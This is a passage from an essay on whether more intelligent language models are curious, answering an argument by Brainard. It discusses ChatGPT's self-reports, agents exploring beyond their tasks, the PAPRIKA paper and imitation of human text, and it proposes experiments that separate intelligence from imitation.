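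ChatGPT's denial is weak evidence that it has no preferences. In her own paper, she describes asking it for a sonnet about cheese and getting one full of praise. She rightly doesn't conclude that ChatGPT appreciates cheese. We should treat its denial with the same caution, because its training, which included people's ratings of its answers, made both replies likely. For the same reason, a newer model's claim to be fascinated by everything would be weak evidence that it was curious.

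The argument that models act only when told to is better, but it needs updating. In 2023, a chatbot typically answered a message and then waited for the next one. Developers now also use language models as agents that can work on a task for hours, choosing which files to read, what to search for and which tests to run. Someone usually still sets the overall task, but the agents pursue many things that nobody specifically told them to.

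By itself, this extra independence shows inquiry, not curiosity. An agent that reads twenty files to find a bug is like the employee who counts reams of paper because his boss wants the number. Without the task, it might have no interest in the files. Scientific work can also be done without curiosity. Brainard discusses AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins with great accuracy, as a case of "uncurious creation". The 722 mathematical manuscripts in OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (October 2026) may be another case, since a model can work on a problem without caring about the answer.

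An agent may be curious even if someone else set its task. A rat that an experimenter puts in a maze may still explore it out of curiosity. An employee sent to count the paper in a cupboard may find an old photograph there and wonder who is in it. With an agent, we would want to know whether it ever explores things its task doesn't require, and whether it will give up any progress on the task to do so.

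Researchers don't always use "curious" for this kind of behaviour. *Training a Generally Curious Agent* (2025) describes PAPRIKA, a method for training language models on records of attempts at many different tasks so that they get better at exploring new ones. The paper defines curiosity as gathering only the information needed to solve a given task, rather than everything there is to know.

That aim is sensible, but it is close to the opposite of curiosity in the strict sense. If the training worked perfectly, the model would never seek information it couldn't use. A model could therefore get better at asking the right questions while becoming less likely to pass the test that monkeys pass. Better questions from a more intelligent model are evidence that intelligence improves inquiry, but very weak evidence that the model wants to know anything.

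Someone could test an agent more directly by giving it a limited budget and a folder that plainly has nothing to do with its task. Opening the folder would use some of the budget. An agent that opened it might have misjudged what was relevant, so the experimenter would first have to check that the agent could tell the folder wouldn't help. It would be more interesting if the agent then opened folders whose contents it couldn't guess and ignored the others. A curious agent should also lose interest in a folder after reading it.

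### Learning from curious people

Even if an intelligent language model did all of that, it wouldn't follow that its intelligence had made it curious. Language models learn mostly from text written by people, who ask questions, pursue odd details and describe things as fascinating. A model that learns to continue this text will tend to ask questions where a person would ask them. If it has learned from stories in which people can't resist opening a mysterious box, it may open the folder because that is what usually comes next.

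More capable models are presumably better at this sort of imitation. If the more intelligent models in a series acted more curious, this could be because intelligence brings curiosity, or because those models had learned more about how curious people behave. Soares makes a related point about emotions in general. An AI might be good at predicting how people talk about their feelings without having any. It might also have some inner process that resembles an emotion but isn't connected to what motivates it.

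Imitation could still produce a real motive, just as children can pick up real interests from their parents. If a model had learned from people to find unanswered questions attractive, and gave things up for the answers in situations quite unlike any it had read about, there would be a good case for calling it curious on the functional reading. But its curiosity would have come from the people who wrote the text, so an equally intelligent model that had learned from something else might have none.

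Training after this stage makes the comparison harder. Some developers train their models for curiosity, which could make them seem curious however intelligent they are. Developers can also train a model to stick to its task, avoid wasting effort, or deny having preferences, which could hide any curiosity it had. So a chatbot's apparent curiosity or lack of it wouldn't refute Brainard's argument or do much to confirm it.

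She doesn't mention that ChatGPT therefore had two possible sources of curiosity in 2023, its own intelligence and the huge amount of text by curious people that it had learned from. Yet it seemed not to be curious. If it really wasn't, neither source was enough, but its own denial and its habit of waiting for instructions don't settle whether it was curious.

To separate intelligence from imitation, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, without training them to be curious, and measure how much each would give up for information it couldn't use. They could then repeat the experiment with text that contained far less curiosity. If larger models still gave up more, Brainard's missing premise would be harder to defend. Preparing the text would be the hard part. Researchers might manage to remove every sentence in which someone wonders about something, but even a dry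 textbook on beetles exists partly because someone was curious about them.
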